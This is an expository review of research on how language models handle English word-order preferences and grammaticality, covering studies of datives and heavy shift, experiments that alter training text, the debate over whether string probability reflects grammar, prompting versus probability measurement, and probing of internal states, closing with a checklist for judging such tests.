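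GRNN was at a disadvantage because the baseline had learned from about nine times as much text. For a fairer comparison, Hawkins and colleagues used a 5-gram model trained on 80 million tokens of Wikipedia, a similar amount of text to GRNN's. They took 2,206 datives from recorded conversations and tested how often each model predicted the order the speaker had used. GRNN was right 81.1% of the time, barely better than the 5-gram model at 80.1%. JRNN was right 88.2% of the time and GPT-2 93.5%.

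### Newer models and degrees of length

Futrell and Levy compared only short and long phrases. In *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences*, Tur, Kamath and Reddy (2025) varied length by degrees, measuring the ratio of the first phrase's length to the second's. They tested 12 Transformers, including GPT-2 and models from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. They dropped genitives and added the order of two prepositional phrases, as in "I went to the mall with my sister". Almost 400,000 of their sentences came from templates, and another 698 came from a collection of parsed text.

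Length affected the preference in all four constructions, but its effect leveled off. In heavy shift, the preference for putting the noun phrase first shrank as the phrase grew, then settled slightly above zero. The LSTMs in 2019 similarly did not switch orders. In datives and pairs of prepositional phrases, the preference did switch. With particles, it changed sharply at first, then moved partway back as the phrase got longer.

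Tur and colleagues then had 126 native speakers compare the two orders in 500 sentence pairs, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how well each model's preferences correlated with the average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking.

| Construction | Lowest of 12 models | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy shift | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Particle shift | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
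| Dative | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Two prepositional phrases | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Agreement was weakest for particle shift, where Futrell and Levy had found their largest length effect. These results are compatible because a model can respond strongly to the difference between short and long phrases and still rank individual sentences poorly. Each person rated 25 pairs, and each pair got about six ratings, so some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human averages, although Tur and colleagues removed the pairs on which raters disagreed most. They report the strength of each correlation but not its direction.

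Larger models didn't consistently match human preferences better, and the smallest GPT-2 had the highest correlation of any model on datives. Tur and colleagues could compare three models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers train further to follow users' requests, on all four constructions. The original agreed better with people in 10 of the 12 comparisons, although the researchers had expected the closest match from instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning seems to move sentence probabilities somewhat away from human preferences, at least for these models.

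### Remembered or general?

A model could favor datives that put the shorter phrase first because it has seen many of them, or because English generally puts short phrases first. Experiments on models that are already trained can't easily separate these explanations. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, separated the two by changing the training text.

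They trained small Transformers from scratch on about 88 million words, close to the size of GRNN's training text. The first version of the text kept its datives as they were. The second contained every dative in both orders, so datives gave no evidence for either order. In the third, they reversed each dative, and in the fourth, they removed them all. Their software missed about 2,250 datives by their estimate, so they added the same number of reversed ones to the second and fourth versions to offset them.

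Yao and colleagues tested the model on 2,000 pairs of dative sentences, such as "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog." For each pair, they compared the model's preference for the first order over the second with the difference in length between the recipient ("the dog") and the theme ("a bone"). A negative correlation means the model favors putting the shorter phrase first. The slope measures how much the preference changes with the length difference, after controlling for animacy and differences between verbs.

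| Datives in the training text | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.43 | −0.174 |
| Each in both orders | −0.33 | −0.081 |
| Removed | −0.24 | −0.048 |
| Reversed | 0.03 | −0.012 (not significant) |

The models that had seen almost no datives still put short phrases first, so the preference can't depend entirely on memorized examples. Reversing the datives canceled the preference without producing the opposite one, which suggests that the rest of the text favored putting short phrases first. Still, removing the datives weakened the preference considerably, reducing the correlation by a little under half and the slope by nearly three quarters.

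To find out what else in the text was responsible, Yao and colleagues took a version with no datives or similar constructions and rearranged the phrases in every sentence by length. The slope was −0.064 after training on short-first text and −0.017, not significantly different from zero, after training on text that was randomly short-first or long-first. It was 0.010 after training on long-first text, and 0.055 when the researchers also put the main word of each phrase last, as Japanese tends to do. The models' preference in datives therefore followed the general word order of the language they learned. Differences in how well the models learned the rearranged text don't explain this, since the long-first models predicted their text better than the random-order models but had a weaker short-first preference.

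Animacy had no significant overall effect in any of these models, but its effect depended on the verb. For example, the unaltered model favored putting the recipient after the object in "leave it to me" but before it in "write me a letter".

Futrell and Levy raised the possibility that some of the length effect in their own models comes from the network's design rather than from English. An LSTM loses some information about earlier words, so it should predict a word better when the words it depends on are close, and short-first order tends to keep them close. In *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026), simulated speakers built from recurrent networks put short phrases first in both verb-initial and verb-final languages when no listener was predicting their words as they went. The paper suggests that recurrence may be the cause,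 in which case Transformers should not have this bias. Yao and colleagues' random-order result is consistent with that. The question remains open for JRNN and GRNN because none of these studies retrained them on rearranged text.

How much models rely on memory rather than generalization also varies with the construction. According to Yao and colleagues, research on fixed pairs such as "peanut butter and jelly" found mostly memorization, with little sign of human-like preferences for new pairs. They appear to be referring to *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences* (Houghton, Sagae and Morgan, 2025).

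Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, found more generalization with phrases like "two fluffy dogs". They rewrote 100 million tokens of Wikipedia so that no noun had modifiers of different kinds, such as a number and an adjective. Models trained on this text had never seen "two fluffy dogs" or "fluffy two dogs", but they preferred the normal English order in 70% to 76% of 150 test items, where chance is 50%. One proposed explanation is that a learner places adjectives next to the noun because they have closer statistical ties to particular nouns than numbers do. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld measured those ties, which predicted the models' choices only 52% to 54% of the time. The models were most consistent with phrases like "these two dogs", whereas people in comparable experiments typically show the strongest preference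 with phrases like "these fluffy dogs".

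## What the scores can and cannot show about grammar

### The objection to probability

Both studies infer what a model has learned from the probabilities it assigns, but an improbable sentence can be grammatical. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". English speakers at the time had probably never seen or heard either that sentence or "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", yet they would accept only the first as grammatical. Chomsky predicted that if we ranked strings of words by how closely they approximate English statistically, grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be mixed throughout the list.

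In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir (2023) argues that language models, unlike people, cannot tell "likely" from "grammatical". He asked GPT-4 whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word after "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". It chose "are", which doesn't agree with "duck". Katzir accepts that later models may get such examples right, but he thinks their judgments would still be based on likelihood.

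Evelina Leivada and coauthors criticized the use of minimal pairs in 2024, as Hu and colleagues report in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* People can judge a sentence without seeing a second one, so a model that needs the comparison differs from them. Leivada and coauthors argue that if probability reflects grammar, grammatical sentences should fall above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it.

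A broader version of the objection is that models trained on strings of words can't represent the structure behind them. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) describes human language as a computational system that works fundamentally differently from these models. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. A probabilistic context-free grammar, for example, assigns a probability to each of its rules for building phrases. Finding out whether a particular model has learned such structure then requires experiments.

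### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues, who include Levy, agree that probability and grammaticality are different things. Their theory explains why comparing probabilities can still reveal something about grammar. It treats a sentence as the result of two steps: somebody has a message to express, and then puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. The probability of a string of words s is

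P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

where the sum covers every message m and both values of g. P(m) is the probability that somebody wants to express m. The variable g is 1 if they express it grammatically and 0 if they make an error. P(s | m, g) is the probability that the words they produce are s.

A "message" includes both meaning and wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages. Each message therefore has exactly one grammatical sentence.

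Let ε be the probability of an error, and suppose there are K different errors a speaker could make, all equally likely. A grammatical sentence gets nearly all its probability from its own message, expressed correctly:

P(grammatical) ≈ (1 − ε) P(m)

An ungrammatical string doesn't correctly express any message, so all its probability comes from errors. If it is one error away from the sentence for m, then

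P(ungrammatical) ≈ (ε / K) P(m)

In a true minimal pair, m is the same in both lines and cancels when we divide one by the other. The ratio is (1 − ε)K / ε, or about K / ε when errors are rare. With K = 10 and ε = 0.01, the grammatical sentence is about 1,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, a gap of about 10 bits. The ratio doesn't depend on how strange the message is, so "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" should be more probable than "Colorless green ideas sleeps furiously" by the same factor as in a minimal pair of everyday sentences.

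If the messages differ, the ratio becomes (K / ε) × P(m₁) / P(m₂), where m₁ is the message of the grammatical sentence and m₂ is the likeliest message behind the ungrammatical one. Hu and colleagues give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". Only the first is grammatical, but people write about "he" far more often than about anyone named Cordelia. Suppose, with an invented number, that the second message is 5,000 times as probable as the first. Being grammatical multiplies the first sentence's relative probability by 1,000, but its message divides it by 5,000, so it is a fifth as probable as the second. Even a model that has learned the rule perfectly would score the ungrammatical sentence 2.3 bits higher.

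The same thing happens with real models. GPT-2 assigns "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon.

Real errors are not all equally likely, so K / ε is only a rough guide. GPT-2's ratio for "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" and "The key to the cabinets are rusty" was only 3.25. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, point out that this type of error is common when a plural noun such as "cabinets" comes before the verb. A small ratio may therefore mean that a model has accurately learned how often people make the mistake, not that it doesn't know the rule.

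### Testing the theory

Hu and colleagues used their 280,000 sentence pairs to test three predictions. They used GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B for English and two other models for Chinese.

If the two sentences in a pair share a message, their log probabilities should be correlated across pairs. They were, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences became less similar in meaning. This is fairly weak evidence for the theory, because almost any model, including one that only counts short word sequences, would give similar probabilities to two sentences that share nearly all their words.

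The theory also predicts that the gap between the two log probabilities correlates with the gap between people's acceptability ratings, which it did in both languages. This correlation should also weaken as the meanings diverge. It did in English, but the Chinese results showed no clear sign of it. The Chinese set was small. It had 213 pairs, compared with 1,883 in English, before the researchers removed poorly matched ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs may have varied too little in how well they matched, or that the software for measuring similarity was worse in Chinese.

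The remaining prediction concerns the threshold that Leivada and coauthors asked for. Hu and colleagues pooled the English sentences, ignoring which ones belonged together, and measured how well the models' probabilities separated the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. Their measure, AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

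When Levy and coauthors compared each sentence with its own partner, the models scored the grammatical one higher about 80% of the time. In the pooled test, AUC never exceeded 0.75. Of the five scores they tried, the best two were the average log probability per token and a version that also corrects for word frequency.

No threshold on raw probability can perfectly separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical strings. Grammatical sentences have no maximum length, so there are infinitely many of them, and the probabilities of all strings can't add up to more than 1. If a model assigns an ungrammatical string any probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences must have a lower one.

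Poor separation doesn't show whether a model has learned grammar, because a model that has learned it can still separate the sentences poorly, and a model that hasn't would too. Evidence that models have learned grammatical rules has to come from the pairs.

Hu and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models which almost always write grammatical sentences do so badly on the pooled test. Their formula suggests part of the explanation. Ungrammatical strings have a total probability of only about ε, so a model rarely produces one, but a single ungrammatical string with a common message can still be more probable than a grammatical sentence with a rare message.

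Hu and colleagues respond to the complaint that people don't need pairs of sentences to judge grammaticality. They argue that a fair test has to suit the system being tested, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by its ability to solve a Rubik's cube. This is a good defense of using minimal pairs to test whether a model's probabilities follow a rule, but it doesn't show that a model can sort single sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical, as people can.

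### What this means for reflexives and word order

Hu and colleagues did not apply their theory to the two earlier experiments, so what follows is an extrapolation from it.

To test reflexives, Hu, Chen and Levy kept the reflexive the same, changed the words before it, and scored only the reflexive. This removes much of the problem with messages. In the Cordelia example, we would compare the probability of "herself" after "Cordelia went to the store" with its probability after "He went to the store". The rarity of the name would no longer lower the grammatical sentence's score, because the name comes before the scored word.

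But openings can also differ in how likely *any* reflexive is to come next. The probability of "herself" is the probability of a reflexive multiplied by the share of that probability that goes to "herself". Only the share tells us whether the model has learned which reflexive fits. With invented numbers:

| Opening | Any reflexive | Share for "herself" | Probability of "herself" |
|---|---|---|---|
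| The mother near the girls saw | 1/256 | 1/2 | 1/512 (9 bits) |
| The mothers near the girl saw | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/256 (8 bits) |

This model has learned something about the rule, since the share for "herself" falls from a half to an eighth when the subject becomes plural. It still fails the item because it assigns a much higher probability to reflexives overall after the second opening.

Counterbalancing the nouns prevents a link between "mother" and reflexives from favoring one condition, but it doesn't balance singular and plural subjects. The ungrammatical sentences always have a plural subject for "herself" and "himself" and a singular subject for "themselves". If a model generally assigned higher probability to reflexives after plural subjects, it would do worse on the singular pronouns and better on "themselves". Researchers could check for this by comparing the shares for the singular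 pronouns with those for "themselves".

The word-order experiments are different because both sentences are grammatical. The factor 1 − ε appears on both sides and cancels, K plays no part, and the ratio of the two probabilities is just P(m₁) / P(m₂). If the two orders have the same meaning, this equals

P(order 1 | meaning) / P(order 2 | meaning)

The difference in bits therefore measures how strongly the model favors one way of expressing the meaning. Chomsky's objection has little force against this use of probability, because Futrell and Levy wanted to know which order was more likely. For the same reason, their results can't show that a model treats any order as ungrammatical.

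Heavy noun-phrase shift is a possible exception. If "announced on Thursday a book" is ungrammatical rather than just unpopular, the scores for the short sentences include a penalty for the error, and the interaction reflects both a grammatical rule and a word order preference.

### Asking the model directly

A researcher can also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, as Katzir did in the duck example, rather than measure probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families.

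Levy and coauthors tested grammar directly by comparing the probabilities that language models assigned to sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In one prompted version, they asked whether each was a good sentence of English and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the answer. In another, they showed both sentences and asked which was better. They ran similar comparisons for predicting words and judging plausibility.

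Measuring probabilities directly generally worked as well as prompting or better. The less a prompt resembled ordinary word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct measurements. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge being tested. To answer correctly, the model needs that knowledge, but it also has to interpret the question and report on what it has learned. For example, a model could have learned English grammar but be unable to answer whether a sentence is grammatical because it had never seen the word "grammatical".

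Katzir's duck example has this problem too, and it also isn't a minimal pair, because "are" and "destroys" differ in frequency and meaning as well as in agreement. Comparing "is" with "are" would isolate the rule better. Katzir would presumably answer that people don't need this help, which is the same disagreement as before.

The problem seems to be worst for small models, as the title of *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) suggests. When Wang and colleagues prompted six newer models with worked examples, the two smallest scored close to chance on BLiMP. But none of the six had been trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, so these results are weak evidence of how well chatbots would do.

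Some evidence suggests that the newest models handle such questions well. Futrell and Mahowald describe a prompt from a critical study that asks whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical, given that "glart" can mean a group of aliens or the act of pleasing. They weren't sure themselves, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics intended and added that it could change if the verb worked differently from "please". Futrell and Mahowald warn against relying on single prompts, and note that a model might use different internal mechanisms to answer questions about grammar than to write ordinary text. If so, a good answer isn't direct evidence about how it writes, either.

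Researchers may have to rely on prompting when a company doesn't disclose its model's probabilities. OpenAI removed access to the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

### Looking inside the model

Wang and colleagues, again including Levy, asked whether models represent grammaticality internally, separately from probability. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and books, and made an ungrammatical version of nearly every one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighboring words. They ran each sentence through a model and recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers it computes to make its next prediction, at the last token. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, to tell the original sentences from the ungrammatical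 ones.

The probe's training data contained none of the kinds of error in BLiMP, but the probe separated BLiMP's pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences better than probability did in all six models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, AUC rose from about 0.60 with probability to 0.76 with the probe. On CoLA, a collection of single sentences labeled as acceptable or unacceptable, it rose from about 0.69 to 0.81.

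The results for BLiMP's tests of anaphor agreement ("The cats licked themselves" against "The cats licked itself") and binding show how much the method matters. The ranges cover the six models:

| Test | Accuracy on pairs, probability | Accuracy on pairs, probe | AUC, probability | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 0.98–0.99 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.78–0.93 |
| Binding | 0.78–0.81 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.65–0.77 |

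On anaphor agreement, probability distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences almost perfectly when each sentence is compared with its partner, but poorly when the sentences are pooled, as Hu and colleagues' theory predicts. The probe does better on the pooled sentences but no better on the pairs. There is therefore little reason to think that probability is the worse measure for the kind of comparison in Hu, Chen and Levy's study.

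A probe could also succeed by detecting any kind of oddness in a sentence. To check this, Wang and colleagues tested their probe on pairs like "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but not equally plausible. The probe did substantially worse than probability on these pairs, which suggests that it responds more to grammar than to plausibility. Its scores were also weakly to moderately correlated with probability, at 0.09 to 0.47.

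Li and Kim (2026) made a more direct check in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. They used an even simpler probe, based on the difference between a model's average internal states for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one experiment, they trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed on new sentences. Across 25 models, its average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points.

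The probes did not fully separate grammaticality from other properties. Probes trained on one set of grammatical contrasts succeeded on other grammatical sets 56% of the time and on sets testing properties such as plausibility or truth 11% of the time. Li and Kim conclude that the probes detect a mixture of grammaticality and general acceptability, with grammaticality dominant.

These results partly answer Leivada and coauthors. Li and Kim's probe classifies each sentence on its own, using a fixed threshold, so the models contain at least some of the information needed for such judgments. But the probe was generally less accurate than comparing probabilities within pairs, and it worked much better in large models than in small ones.

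Neither study establishes that models use this information when they write. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies of syntax in Transformers and note that probing typically gives little insight into causes. To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's behavior changes.

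### A checklist for judging a test

- Do the sentences in a pair express nearly the same message, with only one error between them? If not, a failure may reflect a rare message.
- Are the scored words equally common? If the scored word stays the same, are the different openings equally likely to lead to that type of word?
- What would guessing score, and what would a simple strategy score, such as matching the nearest noun?
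- Does the result hold with different nouns and verbs, and for each pronoun or construction separately?
- If both sentences are grammatical, do they mean the same thing, and did the researchers compare the model's preferences with people's?
- If the model failed a prompt, does it also fail when researchers measure its probabilities directly?
- If the evidence comes from a probe, does the probe work on new kinds of error, and did the researchers rule out probability and plausibility as explanations?
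- Does the conclusion concern what the model's probabilities reflect, what information it contains, or what it uses? Each needs different evidence.
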